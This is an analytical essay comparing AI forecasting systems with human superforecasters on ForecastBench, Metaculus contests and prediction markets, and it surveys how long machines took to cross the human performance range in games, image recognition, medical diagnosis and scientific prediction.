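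On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters. *The Copier Line*, the August analysis of ForecastBench's published data, dates this to 29 June. In April, the superforecasters still led the nearest AI by about 0.039 to 0.059 on the benchmark's Brier-like scale. The institute considered market questions the better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions suit language models because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, while market questions often need judgment about events with no close precedent.

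Seventeen AI entries also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and lists new entries after about ten days instead of fifty. Until shortly before, only one entry had done so. Luck is a less likely explanation for seventeen entries than for one, although the seventeen are not independent, since the top three all came from one company, Torchcast.

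### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* later in July. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are good. The main one is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that improve every few months with forecasts that people made in July 2024. The institute agreed that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until its results replace the old score, any claim of parity on ForecastBench refers to people's 2024 forecasts.

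People may have improved since then, partly by using AI. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting start-up Preseen, writes in the newsletter Telling the Future that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A new round might therefore produce a better human score, but it would be harder to tell how much of that score came from human judgment.

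Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating. Research on its forecasters shows that teams beat individuals. The complaint is only partly fair, because the superforecasters could discuss each other's forecasts halfway through. AI entries don't revise their forecasts on ForecastBench either, so the lack of updating limits both sides. A longer exercise might still favour people if they are better than machines at noticing which news matters.

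Another complaint, from Good Judgment, is that some market questions are dataset questions "in market clothing", because a sports database or a climate record settles them. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with sparse data. In the February survey, many participants thought AI did well on weather, sport and finance but struggled with geopolitical judgment. This doesn't change the tie measured on ForecastBench, but it makes the tie weaker evidence of how well AI would do an analyst's work.

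Comparing one AI system with the median of a group is less of a problem than it was for GPT-4.5 in 2025, because the leading entries now combine forecasts too. xAI averages eight forecasts, and Cassi combines several models. An AI that ties with the median of several superforecasters is probably more accurate than most of them individually.

Luck is a bigger worry, because teams submit many systems and the best ones get the most attention. One superforecaster in the survey wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The margin of error in *The Copier Line* implies that Cassi's score on market questions has a standard error of about 0.009. If twenty equally good systems had independent errors of that size, the luckiest would look about 0.017 better than it was, which is as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market price. The real effect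 is smaller, since systems answer many of the same questions and share some of their luck, but it could easily account for Cassi's lead of about 0.005 over the superforecasters.

Good Judgment preferred a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI was about as accurate as the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives the example of the September 2025 cut, when they stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% was only 0.0064 worse than a perfect Brier score, and a forecast of 100% would have been a full point worse than perfect if there had been no cut. One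 such meeting is no evidence of better judgment, and the Fed holds only about eight meetings a year.

### What copying a price is worth

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for every market question, and that price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. A forecaster who repeats it can do well without knowing anything about the events.

Suppose the market gives ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. It gives ten others a 10% chance, and one happens. Someone who copies these prices has a squared error of 0.01 on eighteen questions and 0.81 on the other two, for an average, or Brier score, of 0.09. An independent forecaster who never sees the prices might correctly sense which events are likely but give them only a 70% chance, and give the others 30%. The squared errors are then 0.09 on eighteen questions and 0.49 on two, for a Brier score of 0.13. Lower scores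 are better, so the copier scores better than the independent forecaster without doing any forecasting.

Suppose a third forecaster starts from the prices but doubts the price on one of the two questions with surprising outcomes, and says 50% instead. The error on that question falls from 0.81 to 0.25, and the average falls to 0.062. For this reason, ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the price, so a forecaster has to improve on the market to stand out. The table converts figures in *The Copier Line* to the benchmark's Brier-like scale.

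| Market questions | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.060 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 0.077 |
| Market price ten days earlier, as shown to forecasters | 0.085 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 0.102 |
| The institute's own models, without the price | 0.235 |

The institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they barely beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. They did much better with it, but still worse than if they had copied it exactly.

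*The Copier Line* compares 527 forecasters with the price and finds that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because ninety entries were close enough to the price to have no real advantage or disadvantage, and a test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding an advantage would do so for about two of them. Before the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better. The 95% interval for the lead over the price was 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi's system and 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters.

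The analysis gives both results more weight because other people had already singled out these two forecasters. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning. It is less reasonable for Cassi. The institute singled it out in July because it had the best score on market questions, and many of those questions would also be in the August data, so much of any luck in its July score would carry over.

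Even so, Cassi's score can't come from copying market prices alone. Copying the price it was shown would score about 0.085, and copying the newest price on the due date would score about 0.077. Cassi scored 0.055. Unless luck accounts for the difference, its system improves on the market price, as the superforecasters did. They had the price too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right."

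Copying the market price may be more common lower down the leaderboard. For one anonymous entry in the top thirty, 67% of market forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. That could be copying, but about half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would give a similar number.

Vaticinus Research, a group that also builds forecasting systems, measured copying in another way in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It compared a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone with one that also uses a forecaster's probability. If the forecaster only repeats the price, the second model does no better. The group measured improvement as the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A gain of 0.09 is like moving from 50% to about 55%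 on the right answer, and a gain of 0.001 is like moving from 50% to 50.05%.

In the 2024 round, adding superforecasters' predictions to the price improved a statistical model's fit by about 0.09. Adding language models' predictions improved it by about 0.001 across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, and newer models added no more than older ones. These figures are corrected for the slight improvement in fit to past data that comes from adding any predictor, even a useless one. The correction removed about three-quarters of the language models' apparent contribution and little of the superforecasters'. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, superforecasters contributed 0.087 more, with a wide interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

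The result is less damaging to the claim of parity than the paper's title suggests. Most of the data came from ordinary models that the institute ran with standard instructions, not from the outside systems that led the leaderboard in July. The outside systems added slightly more, about 0.004, but that gain almost vanished without their best round. The human figure comes from a single round, and some of it may reflect later news. Vaticinus gives the price a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, compared with 0.100 in *The Copier Line* on nearly the same set, probably because Vaticinus used the older price. If so, much of the superforecasters' apparent insight came from ten more days of events, which many of the ordinary models could not look up.

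Neither analysis has been peer reviewed, though both use public data that anyone can check. They support the narrow conclusion that ordinary language models on ForecastBench owe most of their success on market questions to the market price. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested this directly by asking models about 3,000 past prediction-market questions without showing them the price or letting them search. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, while stating the base rate for every question scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, and the newer models overall did no better than the older ones, perhaps because they had no recent news to reason about.

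### The Metaculus Cup and a second close season

Metaculus's contests don't depend on a 2024 baseline. One of them, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone and has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. During the summer Cup, Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win it at 15%, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

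AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Cup, which ended on 5 September, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result suggests that much of the skill now comes from the underlying language models, which anyone can rent, but a contest of this size involves too much luck to rank the systems reliably. Only two of the ten best people in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer, along with two of the spring's leading bots.

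De Neufville calls such contests "exhibition results". The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Its scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which suits a machine that can update every forecast daily. Frequent updating is a real advantage, but it differs from judging a single question better. Ordinary language models with a standard prompt did much worse. In the spring Cup, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 bot came 33rd of 1,130, but only 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*.

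FutureEval, Metaculus's series of contests between bots and its Pro Forecasters, is a stricter test. The bots can't copy the Pros' forecasts because they can't see them, and Metaculus picks its team of ten bots by their results on other questions. In the spring contest, the bots finished 1.25 points behind the Pros, who did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions. The bots made up most of the difference by winning some questions by large margins. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

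*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, puts the bot team only 0.26 points behind the Pros, which is the difference between giving 60% and 59.8% to something that happens. The gap has a p-value of 0.935, but the figures imply that a lead of about six points for either side would also fit the data, so the result doesn't prove the teams are equal. A six-point lead for the Pros would be like the Pros giving 60% to events that happened and the bots giving them 56%. Four Pros still finished above every bot, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

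Part of the bot team's progress against the Pros came from pooling forecasts. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because weak forecasters made the median less accurate.

Two seasons in a row without a significant gap are better evidence of parity than the ForecastBench result, because the human benchmark is current and the bots have no professional forecast to use. They also count against an argument in *Not So Fast*, which cited Metaculus's earlier finding that its Pros led "by a large margin." That was true of most seasons up to mid-2025. However, the bots may have tied with Pros who were using AI themselves.

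### Trading profits

AI developers also cite their trading profits. Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another start-up, FutureSearch, reported a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and a founder told Alexander that his AI was beating the stock market by 25%.

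Such stories are weak evidence of accuracy. People who lose money with AI have little reason to tell a journalist, so mostly successes become public. Someone who started with $35 and bet everything on each of sixteen fair coin tosses would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of ending with $2.3 million, and prediction markets have millions of users. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the profits of a bot that spreads its money over many markets, but nobody outside the company can rule it out without the bot's full trading record.

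A profit also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Alexander notes that plenty of people can find a wrong price, but it takes them hours, while a bot can check hundreds of markets a week. Summer told him that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already made the easy profits. Preseen's systems also missed the top five in the summer Cup, so the size of a company's winnings is a poor guide to its rank as a forecaster. In July, Alexander thought that bots might be slightly better than the best human forecasters in finance and slightly worse in everything else.

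### Conditional questions and long horizons

AI has caught up on questions that will be settled by a set date within months, which are the easiest to score. But decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a particular party wins an election. In a test about a year before the July claim, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists there told Astral Codex Ten that they still expected top superforecasters to be ahead and were preparing a new test.

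Cassi disagreed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Its confidence doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and conditional forecasts are hard to test because they can't be scored if the condition never comes true.

Good conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose a recession makes voters throw out the government. A forecaster may correctly say that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins, even though the opposition would do nothing to cause it. Isolating the cause takes an experiment that nobody can run on a real country. The institute's researchers are instead using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can replay a saved game many times and change one thing.

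People may also be ahead on forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere of the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thought human judgment still had an edge there, but AI forecasters have not been around long enough to test this. ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, most of which cannot be scored yet. Tetlock's early studies found that specialists had little skill at such distances, so any edge over machines might be small. Alexander and Metaculus are running a contest for 2027 that will be open to AI agents, but its questions will be settled by the end of that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, so it will lengthen the record only a little.

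Alexander says that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened before and adjust a little, which fails when the pace of change is new. Some specialists told him the misses may amount to one large mistake, because AI's abilities tend to improve together.

### Room above the best people

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, had predicted that AI would stop at roughly this level. They argued that most of the error in forecasting geopolitical events comes from chance and that trained people are already close to the limit. They expected AI to be unable to beat such people by a meaningful margin, especially teams with simple tools. The 2026 results fit this prediction, but they would also fit a machine that is on its way to passing the best people. Alexander, who disagrees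 with the pair about most things, had found no decisive answer to their argument. He thought that one more year would give a good indication and two would settle the question.

Weather forecasts become useless about fifteen days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has worked out a comparable limit for wars or elections. De Neufville thinks AI has room to improve because some of its faults, such as being unable to read some web pages that people can read, should be fairly easy to fix. He thinks others, such as misapplying probability, will be harder to fix but probably not impossible. Fixing any of these faults would improve forecasts only if they aren't already as accurate as chance allows.

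The disagreements between people and machines in FutureEval are some evidence that forecasts could still improve. When two forecasters have the same Brier score but give different probabilities, the average of their forecasts always scores better than either one. On each question, it improves on the mean of their scores by a quarter of the squared difference between their probabilities. If one says 60% and the other 80%, the improvement is 0.01, whatever the outcome. The Pros and the bots scored nearly the same in spring, but they did better on different questions, some by wide margins, so combining their forecasts would probably have beaten both.

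The gain would be small if the people and the bots usually disagree by only a few points. A typical difference of ten points would give a gain of 0.0025, compared with the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market price in 2024. This is only a minimum, because a better forecaster could also find facts that both had missed.

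## How long machines took to cross the human range, task by task

On ForecastBench, AI systems went from matching the general public to matching the superforecasters in about two years. Whether that is fast depends on how long machines have taken on other tasks, and writers on AI disagree about what to expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that all people are close together on any absolute scale of intelligence, so a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* sets out the argument. On this view, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, whether measured in neurons or evolutionary work, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by comparison. Someone who expects AI to match a chimpanzee in 2030 and an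 average person in 2040 therefore has no reason to expect it to take another decade to match Einstein, when it might take a day.

The argument for a quick crossing assumes that if two brains are nearly alike, a machine that matches one needs little extra engineering to match the other. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts rejects this assumption in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank can be fixed in an afternoon because somebody has already done the design work. An inventor whose home-made car has just reached a crawl still has all of that work to do. Likewise, people may differ in ability because some brains are better copies of one design, which AI developers don't have.

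Grace also explains why people would differ in ability no matter how hard the human design is to improve. Each generation brings new harmful mutations while natural selection removes old ones, and the balance leaves a spread of ability. We therefore can't infer from that spread how hard intelligence is to engineer. One reader suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace replied that repairs are quick only when a good design already exists, and the best AI at any time is by definition the best design anyone has.

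This refutes the inference from similar brains well, but it doesn't show that the human range is wide or that machines will cross it slowly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concedes this and looks for separate evidence that the range is wide. The best runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that such gaps may come from learning or from skills other than intelligence, so they are weak evidence of how far apart people are on Yudkowsky's scale.

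### Games took decades and photographs took three years

AI Impacts (2020) provides a more direct test by measuring how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks. Chess programs took about 50 years to go from beginner to better than any human, and programs for Go and for draughts (checkers) each took more than 30. Programs for the strategy video game StarCraft took about 20 years to go from beginner to a high professional level. That level is still below the best players, so the StarCraft figure covers less of the human range than the others.

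The dates for Go are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs had passed beginners by 1987, but nobody knows how long before, because early programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The end date is 2017. In May of that year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a match of three games, too few to prove it was better. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half of its games against him.

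Go programs then kept improving until at least 2020. In five months AlphaGo improved enough to win 89% of games against its older version, a gain of about 360 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Chess programs took 50 years to climb the roughly 2,000 points from beginner to champion, an average of nine years for every 360 points. The comparison may overstate AlphaGo's progress, since beating an older version of itself could be easier than gaining as much against people. A commenter on Alexander's post noted that a phone could already run a program able to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, so programs can play it perfectly and cannot improve further.

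Machines crossed the human range far faster on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the task is to name what each picture shows in five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained human level on five people who tried the task without training. Their error rates ran from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. Its trained level is the 5.1% error rate of an annotator who had studied many of the categories. A neural network passed the untrained level in 2012 with 15.3% errors, and another passed the trained level in 2015 with about 4.5%. Five acquaintances are a poor sample of humanity, and nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice, since classifying ImageNet photographs is not a popular hobby. A more skilled person would raise the top of the range, so the crossing could have taken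 longer than three years. Machines kept improving until at least 2020, though more slowly.

Yudkowsky claims that a machine should spend much longer reaching the human range than crossing it. ImageNet fits this claim, because image classifiers go back to at least 1998 and so took 14 years or more to reach the level of an untrained person, then three to cross the range. Go contradicts it, because the first Go program dates from 1968 and programs had passed beginners by 1987, so they took at most 19 years to reach the human range and more than 30 to cross it.

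It is harder to say how long machines took to cross the human range in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that systems took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but it dates those two levels to 1996 and 2016, twenty years apart. Both figures cover only the top of the human range. The 1996 system caught 88% of diseased eyes, compared with 82% for the average ophthalmologist, but it wrongly flagged about 17% of healthy ones, compared with 5%. Google's 2016 system caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 6.6%. The correct answer in these studies is the pooled opinion of several experts, so the machines learned to agree with a panel.

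A crossing time can be much shorter if it is measured from a professional's level instead of a beginner's. Alexander had once cited Go as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and one beat the champion Lee Sedol the following March. Taking six months to go from professional to champion is compatible with taking more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion. Studies of judges and clinicians usually compare machines only with professionals, so at best they measure the time to cross the upper part of the human range.

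### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Grace's dates convincing and tried to explain how they could be true when Yudkowsky's picture seemed so sensible. He thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but not why those differences should be large compared with the gap between people and mice.

Another idea was that brains evolved for other work. Catching a ball takes fast, complicated calculation, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be very slow. Weak chess players may be using their brains indirectly, like this, and strong players more directly, which would make the human range in chess very wide. On this theory, the range should be narrow for tasks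 that brains evolved to do. ImageNet seems to fit, because people recognize objects without being taught. Alexander offered driving as a counterexample. His impression in 2017 was that machines had stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander also considered that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls in the human range. This describes forecasting in 2026 quite well, since Metaculus's bots and professionals tied overall but each did better on different questions. It was also true of chess for years after 1997, when people could still find strategies that confused the programs. Alexander wondered why the average should fall in the human range so often.

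The explanation he found most complete was that people are so far above other animals that even small differences between people are large. He looked at the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger by subtraction (5 units, against 2). These numbers can support either side of the dispute, and nobody has a reason to prefer either comparison. This is also why "absolute scale" is the weakest phrase in Yudkowsky's argument.

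On any measured task, the width of the human range depends on the scale. The Elo scale puts a chess beginner about 2,000 points below the world champion, which means odds of 100,000 to 1 against the beginner in a single game. If players were instead scored by how often they beat an opponent who moves at random, both would probably score close to 100%, and the human range would almost disappear.

### The forecasting range on several scales

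ForecastBench is the only low-feedback test in which researchers scored a lay group and a group of proven experts on the same questions, then tracked machines as they passed both. In 2024 the public's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.121 and the superforecasters' had 0.096, a gap of 0.025. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which is 0.154 worse than the superforecasters, and the human range covers 16% of that distance. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would cross the human range in about 1.6 years (0.025 / 0.016).

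The observed dates are close to the 1.6-year estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the public in mid-2024 when it could see market prices, and adding 1.6 years gives early 2026. The statistical tie with the superforecasters came in July 2026, two years after the tie with the public. If the crossing is instead measured from when a model first clearly led the public, which was between the 2024 results and October 2025, it took between nine months and two years.

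The match is less impressive than it looks because the rate of improvement and the observed tie come from the same benchmark. The calculation also combines a gap in raw 2024 scores with a rate from difficulty-adjusted 2025 scores. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed since 2024.

Other scales make the human range look wider.

| Scale | Score of the bottom reference | Public | Superforecasters | Public's gap as a share of the distance from bottom to superforecasters |
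|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, from always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.121 | 0.096 | 16% |
| Square root of the Brier score, from always saying 50% | 0.50 | 0.348 | 0.310 | 20% |
| Benchmark's index in 2026, from always saying 50% | 50 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 32% |
| Brier score, from an invented forecaster who knows only base rates | 0.16 | 0.121 | 0.096 | 39% |

The square root of a Brier score is the typical size of a forecaster's miss, and the gap is slightly larger on that scale. The index figure is larger still, at least partly because the scores behind it had changed by 2026. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the score assigned to someone who knows nothing. Most events that forecasters are asked about don't happen, so someone who knew only that might score much better than 0.25, and the human range would then cover more of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Measured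 by time, superforecasters saw five times as far ahead, since they were as accurate at 300 days as ordinary forecasters were at 60.

These choices don't change when a machine overtakes a particular group, so the crossing time is a sounder measure than the width, though it depends on which groups are compared. The public's 0.121 is a group median, which makes the typical member look more accurate than they are. If the average individual scored 0.15, the gap to the superforecasters would be 0.054, and crossing it at 0.016 a year would take about 3.4 years, still about a tenth of the time Go took.

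### Thirty start-ups on Kickstarter

Two other studies compared language models with people on professional predictions, and in both, the best models were ahead from the start. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a February draft, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested predictions of which new products would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds projects. They used 30 American technology projects that had launched after every model's training data ended and were still raising money. One eventually raised $10 and another $481,926. A language model wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project, and the forecasters saw only the summaries.

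Nineteen models each compared every pair of 30 projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons per model. The researchers ranked the projects by the number of comparisons they won. To produce a human ranking, 346 managers judged three pairs each. Three investors with business-school training also ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any software. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

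| Forecaster | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 79% of the pairs correctly. The paper's results section gives 67% for the best investor, but its introduction and discussion give about 60%.

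The headline comparison is between the best of 19 models and the best of three people, which gives the models more chances to be lucky. A gap as large as that between 0.74 and 0.45 would also not be very surprising by chance alone (p = 0.063), and the average model was only slightly ahead of the best investor. But the models' success was not all luck, because those that had done well before tended to do well again on 26 further projects (a correlation of 0.54). No people took part in that second test.

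The result also depends on the measure. Investors care mostly about finding the few big successes. The five projects ranked highest in the managers' combined ranking raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. By that measure, the managers' combined ranking beat all three investors and did about as well as the strong models.

This study doesn't show how long models took to cross the human range, because nobody tested earlier models on the same projects. It also doesn't include the top of the human range, and Csaszar and colleagues say that nobody knows who the best judge of new ventures is. Their evidence on whether models predict better as their general ability improves is mixed. Models that scored higher on a hard test of expert knowledge and reasoning tended to predict better, but one of Google's small Gemma models beat a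 version with nearly seven times as many parameters, and Anthropic's models did worse than most despite strong results on other tests.

### Choosing the real result of an experiment

The other study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), introduced BrainBench, a test made from summaries of 2023 articles in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists rewrote each summary so that the background and methods stayed the same but the finding changed. For example, they might write that activity in a brain region falls when the study had found that it rises. The person or model taking the test sees both versions and picks the real one, so guessing scores 50% on average.

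On 200 such pairs, 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% correct and fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item were counted. Students gave about 40% of the human answers, so the group doesn't represent the field's leaders. But the models led even the self-rated experts by 15 points, so more senior participants would be unlikely to close the gap.

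Luo and colleagues used each model to calculate how predictable the words in each version of a summary were, given the words before them, and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice. A rewritten summary could be less predictable simply because it had been altered. To test this, the researchers gave the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions, without the background and methods. The models did much worse, so they were using the whole text. They also did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, which makes it unlikely that they had memorized the results. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, which suggests that the models rely on statistical patterns in the literature rather than anything like a scientist's reading of it.

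Models with seven billion parameters, small even then, did about as well as larger ones, and extra training on twenty years of neuroscience articles raised one model's score by 3 points. All fifteen models came from about the same period, so this apparent plateau may not hold for later ones. The models' lead over the neuroscientists also depends on how the questions are worded. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used 100 pairs written by GPT-4 rather than by neuroscientists, and found a smaller but still clear lead.

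In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and scored each model on advances after its training data ended. When asked to choose which of four methods would achieve an advance, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time and the much newer GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, where guessing gets 25%. This large improvement on a task similar to BrainBench counts against a general plateau. Each model faced a different set of advances, so the 26 points are only a rough measure of the gain.

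On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, GPT-5.4 scored 49%, and none of the six models scored above 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without making its effects on breathing worse. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered no, on the sensible grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. Perhaps nobody could have done much better, but Wu and colleagues asked no scientists to answer the questions, so we can't work out the human range or whether any model has crossed it.

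### The crossing times side by side

The table lists the low-feedback tasks alongside the others. Most of the low-feedback tasks have no crossing date because the first machine tested already matched or outperformed the professionals.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Best player | About 50 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
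| Draughts | Beginner | Best player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 10 by the stated estimate, 20 by the dates |
| ImageNet photographs | Median of five volunteers, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |
| World events (ForecastBench) | Public's median, 2024 to 2025 | Superforecasters' median, 2026 | 2 or less |
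| Clinical predictions | Seldom tested | Clinicians | No date: earliest formulas already level |
| Missed court dates | Not tested | Judges | No date: simple regression already ahead |
| Reoffending | Online workers | Not tested on the same cases | No date: two-fact model level with a crowd of workers |
| Kickstarter funding | Managers | Three investors | No date: best models ahead at first test |
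| Neuroscience results | Not tested | Neuroscientists | No date: every model ahead at first test |

Some crossings have no date because nobody tested a machine bad enough to lose, so how long they took is unknown. For language models, researchers could still fill some of these gaps, because old models remain available. BrainBench's seven-billion-parameter models beat smaller ones, so running a series of older and smaller models on the same 200 pairs might show when, or at what size, models passed the neuroscientists' 63.4%. The test would also need to include untrained people, who might do little better than guessing. No such series exists for clinical formulas, because the counts and weighted sums of the 1950s were already about as simple as a formula can be.

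The dated rows don't show that feedback explains why some crossings were fast and others slow. People classifying ImageNet images can check every answer at once, yet machines crossed that range in three years, about as quickly as they did in forecasting. The period also matters. Every crossing of three years or less in the table happened after 2010, when developers had learned to train large neural networks, while chess and draughts programs began in the 1950s and had to wait for faster computers. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that early chess programs searched every line of play to a fixed depth. Each extra move of depth multiplies the work, so even exponentially faster computers would have brought only steady gains. If nobody had worked on computer chess until 2015, machines might have crossed its human range quickly too.

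### Which tasks get studied

The tasks in the table are not a fair sample of human work. Alexander asked why machines so often land in the human range, and another commenter answered that people only hold contests in which both sides have a chance. Nobody pits an accountant against a computer at adding up a spreadsheet, or a computer against a politician at charming a room of donors. The contests people do hold will therefore tend to show machines within the human range.

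Researchers chose many of the low-feedback tasks because they suspected that the experts were weak. Luo and colleagues picked neuroscience partly because they expected people to find prediction hard there, since they can't read thousands of relevant articles and the studies are noisy. Csaszar and colleagues began from decades of research on how badly managers predict the future. Suppose experts are barely better than novices at 30 of 100 kinds of professional prediction. If researchers study 25 of those 30 and only 5 of the other 70, then 83% of the published comparisons will show weak experts, although the true share is 30%.

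Games have the opposite bias, and probably exaggerate how long machines take to cross the human range on a typical task. Chess and Go have leagues, ratings and champions because skill makes a large difference in them. If a champion could barely beat a novice, few people would play seriously and there would be no ratings to measure a crossing with. AI Impacts cautions that most of its well-documented cases are board games.

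The way researchers chose these tasks makes it harder to generalize to other low-feedback work, but it doesn't make any single result wrong. The simple regression outperformed New York's judges regardless of why researchers studied bail. This objection applies least to forecasting, because tournament organisers had picked the superforecasters for their accuracy. Even against them, machines needed at most two years.
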